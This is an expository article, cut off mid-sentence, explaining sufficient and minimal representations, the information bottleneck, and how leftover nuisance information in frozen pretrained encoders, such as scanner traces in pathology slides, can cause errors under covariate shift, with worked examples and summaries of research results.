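# Sufficient and minimal representations: how leftover information in pretrained encoders leads to errors under covariate shift

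## What makes a representation sufficient or minimal for a task?

A pretrained encoder is a neural network, already trained on a large collection of images, text or other data, that turns each new input into a vector of numbers, called a representation, embedding or features. Encoders are attractive because they can be reused. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes the aim as learning generic representations from large datasets so that arbitrary later tasks become easier to learn. For example, a laboratory with a few hundred labelled tissue slides can pass them through such an encoder and train only a small model on the vectors.

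The people who trained the encoder did not have that laboratory's task in mind, so the vector usually holds what the task needs and much more, such as traces of the scanner that produced the slide. This extra information matters mostly because populations change. When a model trained on slides from one set of hospitals is used at another, the extra information may cause errors, have no effect, or even help. In terms long used in statistics, a representation is sufficient if it holds everything the task needs, and minimal if it also holds as little else as possible.

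### A tumour and two hospitals

Let X be the input, here a digital image of a tissue slide, and Y the label to predict. The encoder is a function f, and the representation is Z = f(X). Wang and Jordan (2022) use the same set-up in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, where f maps m numbers to d numbers and d is much smaller than m. An encoder is frozen when its weights stay fixed while someone trains a second model, called the head, for the new task. The head's only input is Z. A linear head multiplies each component of Z by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers also call it a linear probe, especially when they use it to find out what Z contains.

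Suppose every slide has two properties that are visible in the image. C is 1 if the tissue contains tumour and 0 if it does not. A is 0 or 1 depending on which hospital prepared the slide, which is visible from the staining and the scanner. The label Y is the tumour status, so Y = C. C is therefore a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label in every population of interest. A is a nuisance feature, meaning that the label does not depend on it. Real slides vary in thousands of ways, but two binary properties are enough for the definitions and keep the calculations short.

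The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures, in bits, how uncertain Y is before it is observed. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once Z is known. The mutual information I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when Z and Y are independent. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) measures what X adds about Y once Z is known.

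If Z depends on X alone, then I(Z;Y) can be at most I(X;Y), because processing X cannot add information about Y. This is called the data processing inequality.

### Sufficient, then minimal

The idea of sufficiency goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who introduced it in 1922, as *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy* (2024) recounts. Fisher wanted a summary of a sample that keeps everything the sample reveals about an unknown parameter. Machine learning puts the label in the parameter's place. Z is sufficient for Y if

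I(X;Y|Z) = 0,

that is, if the image adds nothing about the label once Z is known. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, prove that this is the same as requiring I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y): the encoder has lost none of the label information. The best possible predictor with access to Z is then as accurate as the best possible predictor with access to X.

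A linear head on a sufficient representation may do much worse than the best possible predictor, because sufficiency concerns what information is present, not how easily a particular head can extract it. For example, suppose Z = (A, B), where B is 1 exactly when A and C differ. Z is sufficient because A and B together determine C. But C is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, and no weighted sum with a threshold separates those cases from the others.

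Sufficiency is also easy to achieve. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) points out that the untouched image is sufficient for every label that depends on the image, yet it is not a useful summary. The second requirement is therefore minimality. A sufficient Z is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, meaning that Z can be computed from any of them. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) gives an equivalent condition, that any irreversible processing of a minimal Z destroys some information about Y. For example, if a representation sorts slides into piles, Z = (C, A) makes four piles and Z = C makes two. Merging the four piles across hospitals loses no information about the tumour label, but merging the last two would mix tumour with healthy tissue.

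Several textbooks identify minimal statistics by comparing likelihoods point by point. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, show that this test is not valid in general, though the definition of minimality still holds. They take an ordinary normal sample and set its density to zero at a single point that varies with the parameter. This changes no probabilities, but the entire sample then passes the test as minimal. The error comes from points of zero probability, which a finite example like the two hospitals can leave out.

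For discrete variables, minimal sufficiency can be expressed in bits. Cvitkovic and Koliander state as a theorem that, among deterministic functions of X, the minimal sufficient statistics are the sufficient ones with the smallest I(X;Z). *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) makes explicit that "smallest" refers to information, not to the length of the vector. A vector with a thousand components can hold just one bit. For continuous inputs and ordinary deterministic networks, I(X;Z) is infinite, which is one of several obstacles to measuring these quantities in practice.

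### Leftover information

How much of what Z holds about the image is there for the label's sake? The chain rule for mutual information allows two expansions of what Z holds about X and Y together:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The encoder sees only X. Once X is known, Z therefore carries nothing more about Y, and the term I(Y;Z|X) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

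I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The term I(Z;Y) is the label information in Z, and I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z holds about the image once the label is known. Federici and colleagues call the latter superfluous information, but "leftover information" is more neutral, since some of it may turn out to be useful. Every sufficient Z has the same label information, I(X;Y), so the sufficient representation with the least information about X also has the least leftover information.

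Now suppose each of the four combinations of C and A makes up a quarter of the slides. C and A are then independent, and each takes its two values with equal probability. The label has an entropy of 1 bit and the image determines it, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit.

| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Leftover I(X;Z\|Y) | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
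| Z = A | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Z = C | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Z = (C, A) | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |

The representation Z = (C, A) holds 2 bits, one for the tumour and one for the hospital, while Z = C holds only the tumour bit. Both are sufficient, but only Z = C is minimal. A pretrained encoder resembles Z = (C, A), with many more components in place of A.

The zero in the row for Z = C depends on the labels being correct. If pathologists mislabel one slide in twenty at random, Z = C is still minimal, but it shares only 0.71 bits with the recorded label and has 0.29 bits left over. A minimal representation has the least leftover information of any sufficient representation, but that amount is not always zero.

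### The information bottleneck

Exact minimal sufficient statistics are rare. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that most distributions have none, and that this led to a softer criterion. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, were after a definition of "relevant" information, which Shannon's theory of communication had deliberately left out. Their example was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and loses none of the words. But it would be a poor summary for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Their solution was to let a second variable Y settle what counts as relevant, and to look for the Z that minimises

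I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

The weight β is the maximum number of bits of description we accept for each bit of information about the label. At β = 0, the optimal solution maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the solution may keep finer detail if that detail is relevant to Y.

On the balanced slides, a constant Z scores 0, Z = C scores 1 − β, and Z = (C, A) scores 2 − β, where lower is better. The constant is therefore best when the weight β is below 1, and Z = C is best when β is above 1. Z = (C, A) is always exactly 1 bit worse than Z = C. In this simple case, changing β only switches the best Z from the constant to C, although the method's appeal was that β would gradually adjust how much information Z keeps.

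The example illustrates a general result. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that whenever the input fully determines the label, a plain copy of the label is optimal over the whole useful range of the weight, and that something close to this holds when the input almost determines the label. They put the weight on the compression term instead, so that it runs from 0 to 1 and a larger value means more compression. Much of the later literature does the same, so comparing papers requires checking which term β multiplies. At a compression weight of zero, all sufficient representations tie. Kolchinsky and colleagues place ordinary classifier training, which minimises cross-entropy loss, at that setting, so it has no explicit penalty for keeping information about the hospital.

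### Why minimality looked attractive

A result by Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, did a great deal to connect compression with robustness. They define a nuisance N as any variable that affects the input and is independent of the label. If Z is sufficient, and N reaches Z only by way of X, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The proof starts from the fact that processing cannot create information. Z therefore contains no more information about the pair (Y, N) than about X, so I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X). The chain rule splits I(Z;Y,N) into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Since Y and N are independent, knowing N cannot reduce the information Z provides about Y, so I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y). Sufficiency makes I(Z;Y) equal to I(X;Y). Rearranging gives the bound I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

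For a sufficient Z, the right-hand side equals the leftover information, which therefore caps how much information Z can contain about any nuisance. With balanced slides, the cap for Z = (C, A) is 1 bit, and Z contains a full bit about the hospital. For Z = C, the cap is zero. Achille and Soatto also show that there is always some nuisance for which the information in Z is within H(Y|X) of the cap, and H(Y|X) is zero when the image determines the label. In that case, a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible if and only if it is minimal.

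Reducing I(Z;X) while keeping Z sufficient lowers the upper bound on the information Z can hold about any nuisance, so nobody has to list the nuisances in advance. This helps because a laboratory may know about the scanner but not that the stain supplier changed in March. A penalty term or noise added during training can reduce I(Z;X). Achille and Soatto expected that with an invariant representation, "the final classifier will not overfit to spurious correlations" between nuisances and labels. They trained a small network to recognise 40 attributes in face photographs, limited the information in its weights (which their theory ties to the information in Z), and then trained a generator to rebuild each face from Z. Under tighter limits, the rebuilt faces kept the right expression and hair colour but had invented backgrounds and hairstyles. This is decent evidence that compression discards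 backgrounds, but the experiment does not measure accuracy on a new population.

Their definition requires a nuisance to be independent of the label. Suppose tumours are still present in half of all slides, but hospital 1 supplies 90% of the tumour slides and hospital 0 supplies 90% of the healthy ones. The labelling rule is still Y = C, so A is still a nuisance feature in the everyday sense, but it is no longer independent of the label and the bound does not apply to it. Z = C remains sufficient and minimal with nothing left over, yet it now holds 0.53 bits about the hospital, because tumour status is a good predictor of where a slide came from. Compression cannot remove this information without also removing information about the label.

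### Populations that change

The source is the population used to train the head, and the target is the population on which the head is used. Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) differs between the two, but the labelling rule p(y|x) stays the same. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, creates such shifts by sampling examples with probabilities that depend only on their features, which leaves p(y|x) unchanged. In the tissue example, both C and A are visible in the image, so any change in the proportions of their four combinations is a covariate shift, including a change in how often tumours come from hospital 1.

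The support of a population is the set of values that occur in it with positive probability or, for continuous inputs, the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Source data do not determine p(y|x) outside the source's support, so no amount of source data can test the assumption that the labelling rule is unchanged there. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that standard measures of how far the rule has changed become ill-defined when the target's support extends beyond the source's.

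A spurious correlation is an association between a nuisance feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for such associations in text classifiers, writes the association in the training data as P(Y=y|A=a) ≠ P(Y=y). In the 90% population above, for example, the probability of tumour is 0.5 overall but 0.9 among slides from hospital 1. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, as when a cancer centre sees more tumours, from those that sampling creates, as when a dataset takes its tumour slides from one archive and its healthy slides from another.

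Spurious and superfluous features are different problems, as Wang and Jordan illustrate with pictures of dogs. In their simplified world, the face is enough to identify a dog, so a representation that also records its four legs is inefficient, but neither feature is misleading. A representation that records only the grass behind the dog is spurious, even though it may be very compact. With balanced slides, the hospital bit in Z = (C, A) is superfluous, like the dog's legs, and isn't correlated with anything.

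### Sufficient for which task, and in which population?

Whether a representation is sufficient or minimal depends partly on the label. If the laboratory decides to audit its scanners and wants to predict A, then Z = C, which was ideal for tumours, provides no useful information when the slides are balanced. Federici and colleagues prove more generally that if one representation holds less information about X than another, there is always some label about which the smaller one holds nothing and the larger one holds something. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The background is spurious for someone classifying the birds by their bodies but relevant for someone classifying them by habitat. An encoder meant for many tasks cannot be minimal for each of them, so finding that a pretrained encoder is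 not minimal for tumour detection does not mean it was trained badly.

Sufficiency and minimality also depend on the population, because every quantity above is an average over p(x,y). The encoder that outputs (C, A) has 1 bit left over on balanced slides and 0.47 bits in the 90% population, even though its weights are the same. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) use as their reference an ideal distribution that gives equal weight to every combination of label and spurious attribute (cows in deserts as often as cows on pasture, and camels likewise). They propose the minimal sufficient statistic under that distribution as a good candidate for the robust features. In the tissue example, the ideal distribution is the one with four equal cells. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to such a distribution in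 practice. If every tumour slide in a laboratory's collection came from hospital 1 and every healthy slide from hospital 0, A alone would be sufficient for Y in that collection and, at 1 bit, as minimal as C.

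## What do pretrained encoders keep beyond the task, and how is it measured?

Every extra label that an encoder has to serve adds to what is left over for the others. Suppose two labels, Y₁ and Y₂, are both functions of the image, and Z is sufficient for each. Z then determines both labels, so I(X;Z) is at least H(Y₁,Y₂). For someone who wants only Y₁, the leftover information satisfies

I(X;Z|Y₁) ≥ H(Y₂|Y₁).

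The right-hand side is the uncertainty about Y₂ that remains once Y₁ is known. An encoder that is sufficient for twenty independent yes-or-no labels, each with 1 bit of entropy, therefore keeps at least 19 bits beyond what any one of them requires. The builders of a general-purpose encoder hope it will serve far more than twenty labels, most of them still unspecified when training ends.

This lower bound holds for every training method. How much information an encoder keeps beyond this minimum, and what kind, depends on its pretraining objective, which is the score that training improves.

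### Four pretraining objectives

Supervised pretraining trains a classifier on a large labelled dataset such as ImageNet, which contains photographs sorted by object category, and then discards the final layer. The cross-entropy objective rewards information that helps predict the category, but has no term that penalises keeping other information. It also rewards keeping information about a background that tends to accompany a category, because that background helps predict the category.

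Contrastive learning needs no labels. The builders make two views of each image, usually by applying random crops, flips and colour changes to it twice. They train the encoder so that the vectors of the two views lie close together and far from the vectors of other images. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, describe the usual loss L as a matching game: given one view, pick its true partner out of K candidates. The loss gives a lower bound on the information that the two views share,

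I(V₁;V₂) ≥ log K − L,

and training raises this bound by keeping whatever helps to find the partner.

Self-distillation does not use the other images. In DINO, which Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The objective rewards agreement between views, so only properties common to both views help. The bound above does not apply directly, however, so the argument about shared information is only a heuristic for self-distillation. DINO also needs separate mechanisms to keep the two networks from converging on a constant output.

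The fourth objective pairs images with text, as in OpenAI's CLIP. The caption acts as the second view, much as Tian and colleagues treat a video and its accompanying text as two views. The objective rewards visual properties that help match an image to its caption. Captions seldom mention the scanner or camera, but information about the scanner can still help if it correlates with the wording, for example if pathologists at a hospital with a particular scanner write longer reports. The encoder can also keep information that doesn't help with matching, because the objective doesn't penalize it. CLIP's vectors do carry traces of the camera, which a later section covers.

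### A nuisance that both views share

Replacing the label with the second view in the definitions of sufficient and minimal makes the two-view argument exact. An encoder of V₁ is then sufficient for the matching game if I(Z₁;V₂) = I(V₁;V₂), and a minimal sufficient encoder keeps only the information the views share.

In the tissue example, let the two views be two crops of the same slide. Both crops show tumour status C and hospital A, since the staining covers the whole slide. Add a third property M, independent of C and A, which is 1 if the slide contains a small cluster of dividing cells, and suppose the cluster only ever appears in one of the crops. The minimal encoder for matching crops keeps only what they share, so it outputs Z = (C, A). Z therefore contains 1 bit that isn't needed to predict the tumour label, and nothing about M. Colour changes strong enough to obscure the staining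 would remove A from what the crops share and leave Z = C, but they would also make the encoder unusable for any task that depends on how strongly the tissue takes up a stain.

Tian and colleagues conclude that good views share exactly the information the task needs. In one experiment, they cut pairs of patches from the same photograph at increasing distances, trained an encoder on each set of pairs, and tested it with a linear head. As the patches moved apart and shared less information, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at 128 pixels on both test datasets. Finding the best distance requires the downstream task, which the builders of a general encoder do not have.

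Another of their experiments controlled what the two views shared. It used short videos of a handwritten digit moving across a fixed photograph. The first view was a sequence of frames, and the second was a single image with the same digit, background, digit position, or some combination of these. Linear heads on the frozen encoder then classified the digit and the background. Each has ten classes, so guessing gives an error of about 90%.

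| What the views shared | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 |
| Digit and background | 88.2 | 53.9 |
| Digit, background and position | 88.8 | 56.3 |

The first two rows fit the argument, since the encoder lost what the views did not share. The fourth row does not fit, because the head did little better than guessing even though both views contained the digit, which a sufficient encoder would have kept. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more bits and that the encoder used it as a shortcut. A shared nuisance can therefore cause the encoder to lose a feature that the task needs. The videos are artificial, with an unusually informative background, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary photographs.

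Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard augmentations remove nuisances in *Views Can Be Deceiving*. They used four datasets that pair a core feature with a nuisance, including Waterbirds, which shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. They trained classifiers to tell two subgroups apart and then measured the error on augmented images. A high error means the augmentations blurred the difference between the subgroups. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for subgroups with different birds on the same background and 11.2% for subgroups with the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. Cropping and recolouring thus erased the bird more often than the background. The other three datasets showed the same pattern, though on one of them the gap was small (16.3% against 13.6%).

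Hamidieh and colleagues also trained encoders with SimSiam, a two-view method that, like DINO, doesn't contrast an image with other images. For Waterbirds, they fitted linear heads on data in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy was 48.3% in the combination where the model did worst (worst-group accuracy). The background alone can't predict the bird in balanced data, so the low score suggests that the bird information was missing from Z or hard for a linear head to use. Rebalancing the pretraining images did not reliably help. Across five datasets and three ways of resampling, the change in worst-group accuracy ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 19.4. Hamidieh and colleagues trained these encoders from random weights on the benchmark datasets alone, and they expect encoders pretrained on ImageNet to do better.

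### A task feature that the views do not share

The dividing cells in the tissue example illustrate a general loss. Let T be the variable that a later task requires. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, prove that the minimal encoder of the first view satisfies

I(V₁;T) = I(Z_min;T) + I(V₁;T|V₂).

The last term is the task information found in the first view but not the second, and the minimal encoder loses all of it. The paper's example is a video paired with its soundtrack. The two share enough information to recognise a person, but the soundtrack helps little with tracking an object across the screen.

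To test this, Wang and colleagues added a term to the objective that raises I(Z;V), for instance by requiring that a second network can reconstruct the view from Z. They pretrained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the standard contrastive method SimCLR. With the added term, linear-head accuracy stayed at 85.8% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 42.8% to 54.2% on a dataset of flower species and from 92.4% to 95.8% on traffic signs. The term also raised flower accuracy by 7.9 points for BYOL, a teacher-and-student method that is closer to DINO. In supervised pretraining, a variant of the term raised flower accuracy from 46.1% to 53.2% and left CIFAR-10 accuracy almost unchanged. Training on labels had evidently discarded some information useful for classifying flowers, or encoded it in a form that a linear head could not use.

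As Wang and colleagues trained contrastive encoders for longer, from 100 to 600 passes over the data, average accuracy on the transfer datasets fell, as expected if the encoders' representations were becoming closer to minimal. The gains from the extra term were much smaller after pretraining on ImageNet (1.0 point on flowers), so the problem may matter less for encoders trained on broad data. Accuracy also fell when the extra term had too much weight, and the researchers warn that irrelevant information may increase the amount of labelled data that a later task needs.

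It is therefore hard to say that any objective produces a minimal encoder, even for its own training task. The theorem assumes minimality, but the evidence that encoders are minimal is indirect, because nobody measured I(X;Z) in these experiments.

### Width and the species nobody asked for

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) uses labels of known coarseness to examine how much information an encoder keeps beyond what its objective needs. In the paper, a representation is Bayes-sufficient if some head on it can make the best possible decision under a given loss. It is Bayes-minimal if it holds only the information needed for that decision.

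Both terms therefore depend on how predictions are scored. Suppose the probability of tumour is 0.55 for one image and 0.95 for another. If only the yes-or-no answer counts, the answer is the same for both images, so Z may represent them identically. If the head must report a probability, Z has to distinguish them. The previous section's definition of sufficiency, I(X;Y|Z) = 0, corresponds to this stricter case. The two cases coincide in the tissue example with correct labels, where every probability is 0 or 1.

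Sevetlidis began with an artificial problem. A sign S determines which of two classes is more likely, and a level T with five values determines how much more likely it is. S alone is enough for the best classification, and (S, T) is enough for the best probabilities. Adding an irrelevant variable U with seven values leaves the best achievable log loss at 0.5038. But even with no change in the population, a head trained on 10,000 examples had a log loss of 0.5043 on (S, T) and 0.5073 on (S, T, U), because adding U gave it seven times as many cases to estimate.

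The main experiment used 30 training images for each of 277 species, spanning 106 genera and 40 families, from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Sevetlidis trained separate copies of a ResNet-18 network, already pretrained on ImageNet, to predict the family, the genus or the species. The "wide" copies output 512 numbers and the "bottleneck" copies output 64. Sevetlidis then froze the weights and used linear probes to predict all three levels of label. The table gives the probes' test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

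| Encoder | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet encoder, no further training | 0.746 | 0.624 | 0.462 |
| Trained on family, 64 numbers | 0.823 | 0.517 | 0.315 |
| Trained on family, 512 numbers | 0.789 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| Trained on species, 64 numbers | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.515 |
| Trained on species, 512 numbers | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.542 |

Training to predict family did not require the encoders to identify species, but a probe recovered the species 31.5% of the time from the narrow encoder and 42.9% of the time from the wide one, a difference of 11 points with a 95% interval of 10 to 12. This is partly because knowing the family rules out most species, but guessing at random within the correct family would be right only 14% of the time (40 families divided by 277 species). When Sevetlidis restricted the probe to species in the true family, accuracy was 36.6% for the narrow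 encoder and 49.8% for the wide one.

The ImageNet encoder (first row of the table) already held more species information than either family encoder. Training on the coarse label removed a little of this information in the wide version and much more in the narrow one, so much of what was left over probably came from pretraining. A frozen encoder skips this training, so none of the information is removed.

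However, the comparison between widths does not control for the size of the probe. A linear probe on 512 numbers has eight times as many weights per species as a probe on 64, so it may recover information that the narrow vector also contains in a form that is harder to decode linearly. The result therefore shows that widening makes unneeded information easier to recover, but not how many more bits the wide vector holds.

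### Why I(X;Z) resists measurement

Computing I(X;Z) does not generally settle such questions, because it is usually infinite for an ordinary encoder, which is deterministic and varies continuously with its input. For example, suppose Z = X, with X spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reading Z to one binary digit gives 1 bit about X, reading it to ten digits gives 10 bits, and the digits continue without end. The label information I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), so when I(X;Z) is infinite, the leftover term I(X;Z|Y) is infinite too. This can be true both of an encoder that keeps information about the scanner and of one that discards it.

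Computers round their numbers, which makes the information Z carries about the image finite but not much more useful, because at ordinary precision nearly every image still has a unique vector. Researchers have therefore often sorted the outputs into bins and computed the information from the counts, but the result depends on the bin width. Wide bins give few bits, while bins narrow enough to separate all 4,096 images in a sample give log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits for any network. Adding noise to Z also gives a finite value, but it depends on the amount of noise.

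Estimators built from neural networks have other limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that the estimate from the matching game cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, or 8 bits for a batch of 256. The variance of another popular estimator grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, describe estimating mutual information in neural networks as "intractable and sometimes vacuous".

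These difficulties shaped a dispute about whether ordinary training compresses a network's representation of its input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training has two phases, in which a network first fits the labels and then slowly loses information about its input. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they also held that this second phase, compression, explains why networks perform well on new data. If so, a network might lose information about the hospital even when the training objective doesn't explicitly require it.

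Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression came from the tanh activation function, whose outputs pile up near −1 and 1 and so fall into the same few bins. They found no compression with ReLU, the more common activation, which has no upper limit. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), which adds noise to each layer so that the quantities are finite, reports no clear large-scale compression phase and finds that the number of phases can differ between layers. Because these results conflict, it would be unwise to count on training alone to remove a nuisance.

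### Probing for a named nuisance

The most common substitute is to train a head that predicts the nuisance instead of the label. For a probe that outputs probabilities, its cross-entropy on new data gives a bound, because no probe can do better on average than the true uncertainty H(A|Z):

I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − cross-entropy of the probe.

If the two hospitals are equally common and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, then Z contains at least 0.8 bits of information about the hospital. This measurement requires only the recorded hospital for each slide, and it works on a frozen encoder even if the training data are secret.

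A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation. As Sevetlidis stresses, a probe may fail because it had too few examples or too simple a form, even though the information is there. Probing also covers only nuisances that somebody has recorded, whereas the main attraction of minimality is protection against unrecorded ones. When hospital and label are correlated, a probe can predict the hospital from information about the tumour. In the 90% population of the previous section, for example, Z = C predicts the hospital correctly nine times in ten. Running the probe separately on tumour slides and healthy slides avoids this problem. The robustness index for pathology encoders, covered with the medical evidence, compares the tissue types and hospitals of neighbouring vectors.

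Kalburge and Lengyel used probes to test whether networks keep their whole input. They studied small networks trained on estimation problems with a known best answer, such as combining two noisy signals about one quantity. Earlier work had frozen a network of this kind, built it into a larger one with a third signal, and found that the larger network performed optimally. A hidden layer that merely copies its inputs would pass the same test, because the raw inputs are also sufficient, so the result doesn't establish that the layer held a compact summary of the evidence, as it had seemed to. Kalburge and Lengyel trained probes to recover both the ideal summary and the original inputs, and concluded that the networks had recoded their inputs without compressing them. Similarly, good performance on many new tasks is evidence that a pretrained encoder's representation is sufficient, but it doesn't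 show that the representation is minimal, because an encoder that discards nothing would also perform well.

### Information that a given head can use

A probe's result depends on the kind of probe. Xu and colleagues turn this dependence into a definition. Choose a class 𝒱 of heads, for instance all linear ones. Let H_𝒱(Y|Z) be the lowest average log loss that any head in the class can reach with Z, and H_𝒱(Y) the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information is the difference,

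I_𝒱(Z→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|Z).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible head, but it can be much lower for a smaller class. In the representation Z = (A, B) from the previous section, B is 1 exactly when tumour status and hospital differ. On balanced slides, Z holds 1 bit about tumour status, but a linear head can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear heads is 0. A layer that computes tumour status C from A and B and adds it to the vector raises the usable information to 1 bit.

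Processing can increase usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage and give the example of an intercepted message in code. The coded message already contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but decoding makes them available. Similarly, a pretrained encoder creates usable information when it turns pixels into features that a simple head can use.

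Usable information is also easier to estimate. For a class of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so using four times as many slides roughly halves it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which is the information in Z that is usable beyond some other variable. If that variable is the tumour label, the conditional version measures how much a head of the chosen kind can learn about the hospital from Z beyond what the label provides.

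A measurement of leftover information holds only for the class of heads used to make it. Xu and colleagues illustrated this on three datasets from fairness research, where the aim is to hide an attribute such as race or gender. They trained features so that one family of neural networks could not recover the attribute, then tested other families. The original family still mostly failed, but the others could recover information about the attribute. A laboratory that will fit only linear heads can reasonably measure just the information those heads can use. If it later switches to a more flexible head, that measurement gives no assurance about what the new head can recover.

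### The label information that is missing

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, approach a frozen encoder from the opposite side. Their sufficiency deficit is

ε = I(X;Y|Z),

the label information in the image that Z has lost. It is zero exactly when Z is sufficient. Nobody can compute it directly for photographs, so they estimate it by comparing two cross-entropies: that of a head on the frozen representation, and that of a larger network trained from start to finish on the images. If the head does almost as well as the larger network, little label information seems to be missing.

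Tavakoli and Bose estimated the deficit on four collections of small images, with ten training runs each. The representation was a list of ten class probabilities from a frozen network. When each collection had its own encoder, the estimated deficit was 0.009 nats for MNIST, 0.025 for SVHN, −0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.011 for STL-10, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The cross-entropies were around 0.9 to 1.2 nats on all but MNIST. With one encoder for all four collections, the estimates were 0.039, 0.018, 0.049 and 0.084, in the same order. Tavakoli and Bose had expected an increase, because the same label number stands for a digit in two of the collections and for an object in the others. A shared encoder has to record which collection an image came from, so the task needs that information here.

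The estimated deficit for CIFAR-10 is negative, which is impossible for a true deficit and illustrates the first of the paper's two caveats. Each cross-entropy is too high by an unknown amount that depends on how well its network was trained, so the difference between them can err in either direction and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on ε. The second caveat is that the paper's theorem, which limits the harm a given deficit can do when someone compresses the representation further, guarantees very little with these estimates. The limit is up to 0.96 nats, as large as many of the cross-entropies.

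Tavakoli and Bose prove that, under covariate shift, the exact deficit in the target is at most ϱ times the exact deficit in the source, where ϱ is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. Suppose the source is the 90% population and the target is balanced. Tumour slides from hospital 0 make up 5% of the source and 25% of the target, so ϱ = 5 and a deficit of 0.01 nats can grow to at most 0.05. If the source contains no such slides, ϱ is infinite and the result gives no guarantee.

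The deficit does not measure leftover information, because it is zero for Z = C, for Z = (C, A), and for the original image.

### A decodable nuisance may go unused

Suppose a probe reads the hospital from Z perfectly. Whether the tumour predictions depend on the hospital is a separate matter, which the head decides. Let Z = (C, A) and let a linear head compute the score

s = w_C C + w_A A.

Two slides with the same tumour status from different hospitals have scores that differ by w_A. If w_A is zero, the hospital has no effect on any prediction, however easily a probe can detect it. In a longer vector, the nuisance may be spread over hundreds of components, but any change in Z whose weighted sum is zero still leaves the score unchanged. Kalburge and Lengyel describe irrelevant information in such directions as compressed by the readout, although it is still present in the representation.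 Sevetlidis points out that adding unused components to a representation doesn't change the predictions, so we cannot tell from predictions alone what an encoder holds.

Conversely, a linear probe may find no trace of the hospital even though a more flexible head uses it, as the features in the fairness experiments suggest. A more direct check is to change the nuisance while keeping the tissue fixed, for example by scanning the same glass slide on two scanners and comparing the head's scores. The difference shows how much the head relies on the scanner for that slide, which probe accuracy and encoder width don't measure.

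## How can leftover information cause errors if the labelling rule has not changed?

Suppose the representation is again Z = (C, A), and only the mix of slides changes between source and target. Every slide keeps its label, so it is not obvious how the hospital bit could cause a wrong prediction.

Under favourable conditions it can't. If Z is sufficient, all inputs that share a vector z have the same label probabilities, and so

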